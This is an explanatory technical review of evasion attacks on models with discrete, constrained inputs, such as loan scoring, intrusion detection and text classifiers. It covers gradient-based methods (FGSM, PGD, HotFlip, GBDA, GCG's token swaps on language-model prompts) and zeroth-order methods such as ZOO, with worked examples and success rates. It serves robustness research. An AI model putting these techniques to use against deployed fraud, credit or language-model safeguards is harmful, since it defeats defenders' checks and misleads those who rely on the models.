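# Zeroth-order and gradient-based attacks on models with discrete, constrained inputs: cost, success and memory

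## What the attacker may see and what the attacker may change

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Researchers had shown by 2004 that such changes could defeat spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to compute them for neural networks using gradients. Much of the work since then concerns images, which suit the attacker because every pixel is a number and almost any small change still leaves a valid image.

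A model that scores loan applications or flags network intrusions takes a row of a table as input. The row contains whole numbers and categories, and the attacker cannot change some of its entries. Language models take tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. There are no intermediate values between two tokens, or between two categories such as renting and owning a home.

A gradient-based attack, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the model's internals to compute how to change the input. A zeroth-order attack, such as ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), uses only the model's outputs.

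### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original input, y its correct class and f the model. The attacker looks for a changed input x′ that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x).

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. A(x) is the allowed set. An input x′ belongs to it if

- every fixed feature, one that must keep its original value, is the same in x′ as in x;
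- every free feature, one that the attacker may change, has a value of the right type and within its range;
- x′ satisfies all the rules that link features to each other;
- the change from x to x′ stays within a budget ε, which limits a distance or a cost.

An input that meets the first three conditions is valid. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the same conditions, expressed as four kinds of rule (immutability, boundaries, type and feature relationships) plus a distance limit.

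The attacker wants the model to predict the wrong class. The loss is a stand-in for that goal, because a yes-or-no result doesn't show which change comes closer to success. An attack can therefore raise the loss steadily and still fail. Suppose an applicant will in fact default, and the model puts the probability of default at 0.7 and rejects anyone above 0.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. A change that lowers the probability to 0.55 raises the loss to 0.60, but the lender still rejects the application. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 and the attack has succeeded.

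### Access to the model

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, so it takes one forward pass. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number per input position, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that position alone increased by a tiny amount. Software computes this gradient with a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the model's operations, using the chain rule to multiply their local slopes. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to compute gradients with respect to the model's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input.

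The backward pass is useful to an attacker because it saves time. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that one forward and one backward pass yield the derivatives for all inputs together. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) trained a loan model with 47 inputs on records from the US lending platform Lending Club. A backward pass through that model gives all 47 derivatives at once, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs would have to nudge the inputs one by one and query the model after each nudge. However, the backward pass requires extra memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass.

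White-box access means that the attacker or tester can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. With score access, these are class probabilities or similar numbers; with label-only access, they are just the predicted class. In the default example above, an attacker with scores would see the fall from 0.7 to 0.55, while an attacker with only labels would get "reject" both times and not learn which way the score moved. NIST uses the term gray-box for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, running a gradient-based attack on it, and trying the results on the target.

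*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks by the information they use, because labels like "oracle attack" leave this unclear. This classification is useful because an attack can use less information than the attacker has. For example, the 2021 work on the Lending Club model assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters, but one of its two attacks, the genetic search MoEvA2, needs only the predicted probabilities. MoEvA2 is therefore a zeroth-order attack even when the attacker knows the parameters.

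An attacker's access to the model does not determine which changes are allowed. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) treats the attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate assumptions. An outsider filling in a form may know very little about the model but be free to change many features, while an auditor at the bank may have all the parameters and still want to test only what an applicant could really submit. Comparing a white-box attack that may change anything with a black-box attack that must follow the form's rules therefore mixes the effect of gradients with the effect of the rules.

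### One loan application and its rules

The following application is invented, but its restrictions are of the kinds that occur in real credit data.

| Entry | Value | Restriction | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 14 March 1981 | Fixed feature | Any other date |
| Open credit accounts | 7 | Whole number | 7.4 |
| Loan amount | $10,000 | Range set by the lender | −$500 |
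| Housing (rent, own, mortgage) | mortgage, as [0, 0, 1] | One category at a time | [0, 0.3, 0.7] |
| Mortgage debt, card debt, total debt | $120,000, $4,000, $124,000 | Total equals the sum | A total of $110,000 with the same parts |
| Term, monthly interest, instalment | 36 months, 1%, $332.14 | Repayment formula | A 60-month term with the same instalment |

The housing entry is one-hot encoded as a row of zeros with a single one in the column of the chosen value. The model treats the three columns as ordinary numbers, so a gradient-based attack can propose a value of 0.3 in the column for a home owned outright. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) counts such a row as invalid if it contains anything other than zeros and ones, has more than one active column, or has none. A swap, which replaces one allowed discrete value with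 another, therefore changes exactly two columns. Tokens behave like a category with very many values.

Rules between features are harder to satisfy, because changing one feature can force changes in others. In the Lending Club data, the instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T as I = L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1). If the applicant asks for 60 months instead of 36, the instalment therefore has to fall to $222.44. Simonetto and colleagues listed 10 such relationships for these data, 7 of them non-linear, along with 94 boundary conditions and 19 fixed features that the lender controls.

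To test how much the rules matter, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the distance limit. On 4,000 applications, PGD changed the model's decision in 22.2% of cases, but none of the altered applications was valid. Plain PGD has no way to keep an instalment consistent with its loan, so the result doesn't show that gradient-based attacks fail in general. It shows that, without a validity check, an attack's reported successes can all be invalid inputs.

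Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, distinguish limits on the adversary from limits of the domain. In credit data, a domain limit is that nobody can have 7.4 credit accounts. A limit on the adversary is that an applicant cannot set the interest rate. A dishonest employee of the lender perhaps could, and for that attacker the rate is a free feature, meaning one the attacker can change. Sheatsley and colleagues started with roughly the hypothesis that a model for network data is safe if enough of its features are fixed. They abandoned it because their attacks still reached misclassification rates above 95%. Even with five randomly chosen free features, about half of their attempts succeeded.

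Someone also has to specify the rules that define a valid input. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), structural rules are available from how the features were built, but relations between features are difficult to specify and have to be learned from the data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), whose test domains include loan processing, also proposes a procedure for learning these relations. Rules learned from data can be too strict. The ranges for the Lending Club model are the minimum and maximum values in the training set, so a legal loan slightly larger than any in that set would count as invalid.

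### Why a small distance need not be a small change

For images, a limit on distance is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. The common choices are L2, the straight-line distance; L∞, the largest change to any single feature; and L0, the number of features changed. Sheatsley and colleagues object that nobody looks at network traffic in this way, and the objection also applies to loan forms. Kireev and colleagues ask whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, a question that has no sensible answer.

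One-hot encoding can also make categorical changes look misleadingly large next to numerical ones. Swapping one category for another always has an L2 length of √2, about 1.41, whichever categories are involved. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that changes to numerical features can deceive a model at much smaller distances. Suppose that incomes in the training data run from zero to $10 million and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1. Raising a stated income from $60,000 to $160,000 is then a step of 0.01, and switching from renting to owning is a step about 140 times as large.

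The choice of limit can thus implicitly determine which features the attacker may change. Simonetto and colleagues gave their attacks on the Lending Club model an L2 budget of 0.2 and put the largest possible distance at 6.86, the square root of 47, which implies that the distance is computed over all the one-hot columns. Taken literally, that budget rules out changing any categorical feature. The limit used by Silva and colleagues is, if anything, too loose. Their threshold for a plausible change is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical ones, so an attack could change every categorical feature without exceeding it.

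A small distance between the original and altered inputs also doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, gives the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature has changed, but a rejection would now be correct, and the formal problem above, which holds y constant, would wrongly count it as a success. Kireev and colleagues do not require the true class to stay the same, and count any attack that is feasible, affordable and achieves the attacker's goal. That seems right for fraud, where a stolen card is stolen whatever phone the thief uses, but less convincing for credit, where the altered facts may affect whether the borrower repays.

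Kireev and colleagues propose replacing distance with cost, for instance in dollars. Raising a feature can have a different cost from lowering it, and changes between categories can have costs without a defined distance between them. Someone must estimate these costs, and a defender may not know the attacker's prices. Kireev and colleagues reply that a lower bound is enough for a defender, and that choosing a sensible ε for a distance also requires domain knowledge.

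### Why a tester with full access may do without gradients

A white-box tester looking for the worst case can't always use gradients, because some models have no useful ones. Decision-tree ensembles, which are common in credit and fraud work, are an example. Each tree sends an input left or right by comparing one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds a constant (*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, 2024). If a tree splits at an income of $50,000, then moving from $42,000 to $43,000 changes nothing, so the slope is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and has no slope. Simonetto and colleagues could not run their gradient-based attack on random forests for this reason, but MoEvA2 succeeded with valid inputs for 41.51% of the applications against a random forest for loans. A zeroth-order attack that estimates slopes from very small steps has the same problem, because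 it will mostly measure zeros.

A tester can use a model's internals without using gradients. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) translate the trees into a mixed-integer linear program and use a solver to find the nearest input that evades them. This method needs the trees themselves but no gradients, so it is neither zeroth-order nor gradient-based.

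Neural networks do have gradients, but these can be uninformative even when successful attacks exist, a condition called gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues list non-differentiable components and saturated units among its causes, and they warn that sharp-edged plateaus around the data can also make gradient estimates from scores fail. Their label-only Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves in random steps along the boundary of the wrong class towards the original input. On image models, it needed changes about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks, and it broke a defence that relied on masking. However, this evidence comes from images, where the attack can start from random pixels, whereas a random loan application would rarely satisfy the repayment formula. A tester can also keep the gradient-based attack and substitute an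 approximation during the backward pass, a technique that NIST describes and that defeated several masking defences.

Memory can also prevent an attacker from using gradients. According to *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018), the storage for a backward pass grows with the number of intermediate variables. The Lending Club network has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, so it produces 112 hidden values per application, which any laptop can hold. A large language model with a long input produces far more. A forward pass alone can discard a layer's results once later layers no longer need them, so a machine may have enough memory to query such a model but not to compute its gradients.

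### Cost, success and memory

Dyrmishi and colleagues define an attack's efficiency by its computation time, memory use and number of queries. The number of queries matters most to an outsider, who may face rate limits or attract attention. Running time matters more to a tester who has the model in house. It also suits gradient-based attacks better, because a query count leaves out the backward pass, which a fair comparison has to include.

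Success here means the valid success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack found a valid input that the model misclassifies. Many studies instead report robust accuracy, which is the model's accuracy after an attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% only if the tester attacks only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. In one of the 2024 experiments on loan data, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 27.1%. The attack therefore found a valid evasion for 42.4 out of every 69.5 correctly classified applications, a valid success rate of 61%. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy count an invalid result as a correct classification, so invalid applications don't inflate the attack's success rate.

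Memory means the peak amount an attack uses while it runs, including the model itself. An attack can take longer than planned and still finish, but it cannot run if it needs more memory than is available.

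## How a gradient attack chooses a change, and why discrete values upset it

A gradient-based attack works from a straight-line approximation of the loss that holds near the current input. If g is the gradient at x and η is the change to the input, then

ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Each term is the slope at one input position times the change in the value there. An attacker who has the gradient can maximise this sum without running the model again, which makes the attack fast. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a category or a token cannot change by a small amount.

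### One step: FGSM

Suppose the budget lets every position move by at most ε, which is an L∞ limit. The terms of the sum don't affect each other, so the best choice is to move each position by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, or εmn for n positions with an average absolute slope of m. The rise therefore grows with the number of positions, although no position moves further than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that image models are vulnerable because hundreds of tiny changes add up. Their clearest case was a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten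 3s from 7s. Its score is exactly linear in the pixels, so FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For a loan form with five free features, the linear approximation adds up only five terms. Each feature has to move further to produce the same total, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Neural networks deviate from it even at distances that count as small for images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist, though FGSM can still succeed when its prediction is inexact.

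One-hot columns cause a further problem. The applicant with a mortgage from the previous section has the housing entry [0, 0, 1] for rent, own and mortgage. If the gradient of the loss in those columns is [0.3, 0.9, 0.4], all three slopes are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 gives [0.3, 0.3, 1.3]. This is not a valid category, and because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, it ignores that the slope for owning is three times the slope for renting. Rounding to the nearest allowed value restores the mortgage. The same happens in any column of zeros and ones when the attack has an L∞ budget below 0.5, however good its gradient is.

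### Repeated steps and smaller changes

PGD recomputes the gradient after each of several short steps. Its usual form is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ)),

where α is the step size, gᵗ is the gradient at the current point, and Π moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random starting points near the original image. They tested a network that they had trained on attacked photographs. It kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so a tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε did worse still: they learned to handle those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

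For this reason, PGD with several steps and restarts replaced single-step FGSM as the basic robustness test. Many image benchmarks now use AutoAttack, a suite from 2020 that combines PGD variants with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. FGSM is still useful as a quick check because a model that fails it is not robust, but passing it is little evidence of robustness.

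Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their allowed region was a continuous box, though, so PGD could stop anywhere in it. The point with the highest loss in such a box may be far from any valid combination of categories, so the result doesn't apply to discrete inputs.

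Other attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundary between two classes as flat, moves to the nearest point on it, and repeats from there until the class changes. On a small digit classifier, its changes were a fifth the size of FGSM's but took 110 milliseconds to compute, compared with 20 for FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put distance and misclassification into one objective. To make the model predict a chosen wrong class t, they

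minimise D(x, x′) + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(Z* − Z_t, −κ).

D is the distance. Z_t is the model's logit for class t, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability, and Z* is the highest logit among the other classes. The term f is positive while Z_t is below Z*, and it stops falling once Z_t exceeds Z* by the constant κ. The constant c sets how much weight success gets relative to keeping the distance small. Too small a c leaves the input almost unchanged and still correctly classified, while too large a c changes it more than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works. When comparing objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per input, compared with one for FGSM.

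Carlini and Wagner chose logits because probabilities barely change when a model is confident. For one objective based on probabilities, the average slope was about a millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial one, so no single value of the weight c worked along the whole path between them. Their attack succeeded every time against a defence called defensive distillation, against which earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

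Digital images are also discrete, since each pixel takes one of 256 values. Carlini and Wagner ignored this during optimisation, rounded at the end, and changed pixels one at a time if rounding had spoiled the result. This repair never failed in their experiments. However, rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510 of its range, while it can move a yes-or-no feature by half its range. Whole-number features fall between the two, with rounding hardly mattering for a loan amount in dollars but mattering a good deal for a count of credit accounts.

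### How a gradient ranks swaps

An attacker can avoid fractional values by using the gradient only to compare valid swaps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for text. To replace value a with value b, the attack subtracts the one-hot vector of a and adds that of b, so the change is η = e_b − e_a. Putting this into the approximation gives

predicted change in loss = g · (e_b − e_a) = g_b − g_a.

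In the housing example, switching from mortgage to own is predicted to change the loss by 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and switching to rent by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Renting is predicted to lower the loss even though its slope is positive, because the switch also sets the mortgage column to 0, and that column has a higher slope. FGSM maximises the approximation over a box around the input, and HotFlip maximises the same approximation over the allowed swaps.

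With gradients, an attacker can score every possible single swap using one forward and one backward pass. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 such swaps, and an attacker without gradients would need a query for each to get the exact losses. To choose several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the b most promising partial solutions after each swap and computes a new gradient for each. For r swaps, this takes on the order of br forward and backward passes. Computing exact losses instead would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

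With a beam width of ten, the attack made a character-based news classifier assign at least 90% confidence to a wrong class for more than nine in ten articles. It clearly outperformed a black-box attack, but that attack tried random character changes, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-designed search would have done.

Requiring word swaps to preserve meaning sharply reduced the success rate. For a classifier of film reviews that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them) and the same part of speech, among other conditions. Under these rules, one or two swaps could fool the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

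### When the gradient picks the wrong swap

Consider a model with two features, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Its score is

z = 1 − 2a + 1.5a² − 0.2b − 1.2b²,

and the attack succeeds if z is negative. The original input is (0, 0), where z = 1. The slopes there are −2 for a and −0.2 for b, so the gradient ranks a far ahead of b.

| Change from (0, 0) | Predicted z | Actual z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
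| a becomes 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Failure |
| b becomes 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Success |
| Both become 1 | −1.2 | −0.9 | Success, with two changes |
| FGSM, step 0.49 | −0.078 | −0.006 | Success until rounding restores (0, 0) |

The ranking is wrong because the slopes change along the way. As a goes from 0 to 1, its slope rises from −2 to +1, averaging −0.5, which is the true effect of the swap. The slope for b falls from −0.2 to −2.6, averaging −1.4. The gradient at the starting point gives only the initial slopes, −2 and −0.2. If the features were continuous, an attacker could limit the error by taking a shorter step. For example, raising a by 0.1 would have a predicted effect of −0.2 and an actual effect of −0.185. A swap doesn't allow this because it always makes the full change from 0 to 1.

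Recomputing the gradient after the swap doesn't help here. At (1, 0), the slope for a is +1, so the gradient predicts that changing a back to 0 will lower z by 1, while changing b will lower it by only 0.2. A greedy attack would switch a on and off indefinitely. If it can't change the same feature twice, it changes b next and succeeds, but with two changes when one was enough. Evaluating both single swaps at the start would have found the right one in two queries.

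How often this happens in real models depends on the data. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing a single feature to change. One used the size of the gradient at each feature, and the other computed the exact loss for every value of every feature. Both then tried all the values of the chosen feature, so any difference in success comes from picking the wrong feature.

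| Data | Values per feature | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records | 1,103 | 41.5% success, 2 s | 66.1% success, 35–39 s |
| News articles (characters) | 70 | 32.4% success, 0.4 s | 41.2% success, 15 s |
| Gene sequences | 5 | 61.7% success, 0.03 s | 72.1% success, 0.9 s |

Using the gradient took 94% to 98% less time than the exact method but lowered the success rate by 9 to 25 percentage points. The time saved matters little for the gene sequences, where the exact method took less than a second.

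Language models have tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position, so testing them all takes a lot of computation. Attacks usually use the gradient to shortlist tokens, then compute exact losses to choose among them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that appends a string of tokens to a prompt, does this. *ADAPT* (2026) tested GCG's ranking while searching for prompts that strongly activate specific internal features of a language model. Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, the swaps that improved the objective were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the better-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the candidates came from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements had favourable gradients. The gradient is thus reasonable for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist but poor for choosing the best swap within it.

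*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this tolerance for error. It replaces GCG's true gradient with a predicted one but keeps the exact check, so an imperfect ranking wastes some candidates but does not cause any swap to be scored wrongly. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead considers only tokens close to the current one, where the approximation is most accurate. This is possible for tokens because some embeddings are closer together than others, but not for plain one-hot categories, where every swap has the same length. Even for tokens, the restriction rules out distant swaps that might succeed.

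### Optimising probabilities instead of values

A continuous relaxation replaces the choice of a category with a set of probabilities. The housing entry might become 0.1 rent, 0.6 own and 0.3 mortgage. The attack adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps and draws categories from them at the end. The objective is the expected loss, the average loss over inputs drawn from the probabilities.

In principle, this loses nothing. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and the attack can reach that value by putting all the probability on the best input. In the two-feature example, let p and q be the probabilities that a and b equal 1. The expected score is

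1 − 0.5p − 1.4q,

because a swap of a lowers the score by 0.5 and a swap of b by 1.4. The slopes are now the true effects of the swaps, and they rank b first. But if the attack feeds p and q into the model as if they were values of a and b, it gets the original formula back, with slopes of −2 and −0.2 at the start. Averaging the model's outputs gives the right ranking, and running the model on an averaged input does not.

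Unfortunately, the exact average is rarely affordable. As *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) notes, with k features of d categories each it is a sum over dᵏ inputs. Attacks therefore estimate it from random samples. A hard choice between categories has no useful derivative, so they commonly use the Gumbel-softmax, which turns each sample into a soft choice:

s_j = exp((θ_j + G_j)/T) / Σ_k exp((θ_k + G_k)/T).

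Here θ_j is the adjustable preference for category j, and G_j is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. If the attack took the category with the largest θ_j + G_j, it would draw each category with exactly the intended probability. The formula replaces that single choice with weights that sum to one, and the temperature T controls how evenly they are spread. A low temperature gives samples that are almost one-hot but have erratic gradients, often close to zero, while a high temperature gives smoother gradients but feeds the model mixtures that no real input contains.

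A straight-through gradient avoids feeding the model such mixtures. The forward pass uses the hard one-hot choice, and the backward pass uses the slopes of the soft one as though the model had received it. This gradient is biased because it measures slopes at valid inputs rather than the effects of whole swaps. How much the bias matters depends on the probabilities. In the two-feature example, if almost every sample is (0, 0), the model's slopes are −2 and −0.2, and the ranking is as wrong as before. If each feature is 0 in half of the samples and 1 in the other half, the average slopes are −0.5 and −1.4, which equal the true effects. This exact match is special to quadratic scores, but sampling both ends of a jump generally gives more information about it than sampling one.

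Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built a text attack called GBDA on the Gumbel-softmax. It passes the model a weighted average of token embeddings and adds penalties for unnatural text and for changes of meaning. It reduced the language model BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%. The starting point of such an attack is a compromise between staying close to the original text and keeping the gradients large enough to change it. GBDA starts with a preference of 12 or 15 for each original token and zero for all others, which puts about 84% or 99% of the probability on the original with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which needs a faithful copy of the original text but no samples, uses a preference of 20, for a probability of 99.994%.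 Each alternative token then has a probability of about two in a billion. The slope with respect to its preference shrinks in proportion, so plain gradient steps would hardly change that preference.

The relaxed optimum and the best discrete input can differ for several reasons. If the attack feeds fractional values to the two-feature model, the lowest score is −1.07, at a = 2/3 and b = 1, while no valid input scores below −0.9. Rounding finds the best valid input here, but it made the FGSM point in the table fail after the unrounded point had succeeded. The budget is also approximate. Xu and colleagues want to limit the number of changed features, which has no derivative, so they penalise the sum of −ln(probability of the original category) over all features. For small probabilities of change, this sum is close to the expected number of changes. However, a feature that changes with 99% probability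 adds 4.6 to the sum instead of about 1, and this amount grows without limit as the change becomes certain. The penalty therefore discourages probabilities of change near 1, and some samples will keep the original value.

The attacker therefore has to draw samples and test them on the real model. Guo and colleagues warn that some draws can fail even after a successful optimisation, and they draw up to 100 times until one succeeds. If each draw succeeds with a probability of 5%, it takes 20 draws on average, and all 100 fail about 0.6% of the time. Most of the computation happens earlier, during the optimisation. GBDA takes 100 steps with ten samples each, so it runs 1,000 samples forwards and backwards through the target model and the models that score fluency and meaning. The whole attack took about 20 seconds per text, similar to a leading black-box attack.

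Xu and colleagues also allowed 100 draws for each setting of their penalty. On the intrusion records with up to five changes, their relaxation attack succeeded 96.6% of the time in 15 seconds. A greedy search with exact losses reached 91.2% in 43 seconds, and a greedy search that used gradients to choose the features reached 82.4% in 5 seconds. But on the gene sequences, where each feature has only five values, an exhaustive search of the most influential features with up to three changes matched the relaxation's success rate in less than half the time.

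Oddly, the relaxed attack succeeded 46.3% of the time with single changes to news articles, five points more than a search that tried every allowed swap and kept the one with the highest loss. This is possible only if a lower-loss swap often changed the predicted class when the highest-loss swap did not, so small differences between these methods deserve some caution.

The Gumbel Attack in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* reduces the work per input in a different way, by training a separate model in advance to propose changes. This is worthwhile if the attacker has a very large number of inputs.

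Sampling produces real categories, but the resulting input may be invalid. Both GBDA and the attack by Xu and colleagues draw each feature independently, so a draw can combine a new loan term with the old instalment. Text has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed when they converted the attacked text to ordinary characters and back, because the tokeniser split the words differently. They measured accuracy after this conversion, so these changes don't inflate their success rates. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens, a limitation that *SPARTA* (2025) notes when using it as a white-box baseline.

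### Borrowing gradients from a substitute model

None of these methods works directly on a random forest, because its slopes are zero almost everywhere. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which computes gradients on a substitute, such as a neural network trained on similar data or on the target's answers. Mądry and colleagues count this as a zeroth-order attack because it never uses the target's gradients. A comparison of the resources attacks use is more informative if it counts both the gradient computations on the substitute and the queries to the target for labelling data and testing candidates.

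The success of a substitute attack depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened photograph classifier directly with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. Candidates from a separately trained copy, hardened in the same way, reduced it only to 64.2%, and those from a copy with ordinary training only to 86.0%. According to *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), substitute attacks usually need large changes and have relatively low success rates.

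Relaxations suit transfer attacks because one optimisation supplies many candidates. Guo and colleagues optimised token probabilities on the language model GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts from them to try on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels. This reduced BERT's accuracy on news articles to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, not counting the gradient steps on GPT-2. BERT-Attack, which uses the target's scores, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries. The transferred texts were less similar to the originals than texts optimised directly on BERT, with a similarity score of 0.69 against 0.82.

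A reported transfer rate can be higher than the attack's overall success rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of inputs that fool the target among those that fooled the substitute. If an attack fools the substitute on half of the applications and 80% of these also fool the target, the transfer rate is 80%, but the success rate over all applications is 40%.

The image and text results above all concern transfer between neural networks. A smooth substitute for a random forest can give the right direction for a change but miss the exact threshold. If the forest changes its decision at an income of $50,000, a candidate at $49,000 fails even if the substitute predicted success. Hybrid attacks, which Dyrmishi and colleagues list separately, use the target's outputs to adjust such candidates.

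## How a zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can't run a backward pass can still estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and comparing the model's scores before and after. The estimate can then replace the true gradient in the gradient-based attacks described above. Each estimate requires querying the model, and most research on gradient estimation since 2017 has tried to reduce the number of queries.

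### ZOO: one coordinate at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned the Carlini–Wagner attack into a zeroth-order one. The original needs the model's internals both for the logits in its objective and for the backward pass. ZOO replaces the logits with the logarithms of the class probabilities. To make the model predict a chosen class t, it uses

f(x′) = max(log F* − log F_t, −κ),

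where F_t is the probability of class t and F* is the highest probability among the other classes. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, for the same reason that Carlini and Wagner preferred logits to probabilities. The attacker loses nothing by this substitution. A class probability is the exponential of its logit divided by a total that is the same for every class, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. This assumes that the model returns all its probabilities at full precision.

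To estimate the slope at input i, ZOO moves that input up and down by a small h and takes the symmetric difference:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a row of zeros with a one in position i. Each slope takes two queries, and the error shrinks with h². Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If an online service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, a step that small usually won't change them, so the estimated slope will be zero.

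The same two queries, plus one at x itself, also give the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes:

ĥᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − heᵢ)] / h².

The value f(x) is the same for every input, so this takes only one extra query per round. ZOO can then take a Newton step, −η·ĝᵢ/ĥᵢ, where η is the step size. With η = 1, this step goes to the lowest point of the parabola that fits the measurements. If ĥᵢ is zero or negative, there is no lowest point, so ZOO takes a plain step of −η·ĝᵢ instead. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the score was z = 1 − 2a + 1.5a² − 0.2b − 1.2b², and the attacker wanted it below zero. At (0, 0), ZOO measures a slope of −2 and a second derivative of 3 for a, so a full Newton step moves a to 2/3. For b, it measures a slope of −0.2 and a second derivative of −2.4, so it takes a plain step of 0.2η.

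The alternative is Adam, a common training algorithm. For each input, it keeps a running average M of the slopes and a running average v of their squares:

M ← 0.9M + 0.1ĝ,  v ← 0.999v + 0.001ĝ².

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, Adam moves the input by −ηM/√v, with a tiny constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. On an input's first update, M equals ĝ and √v equals the absolute value of ĝ, so the input moves by η however steep the slope is. Adam clearly outperformed plain gradient steps, and it was usually faster than Newton's method and needed smaller changes. Rounding may partly explain the advantage over Newton's method. An error of one ten-millionth in the loss, normal for single-precision arithmetic, changes the estimated slope by 0.0005 but the estimated second derivative by 10, because the formula for the second derivative divides by h².

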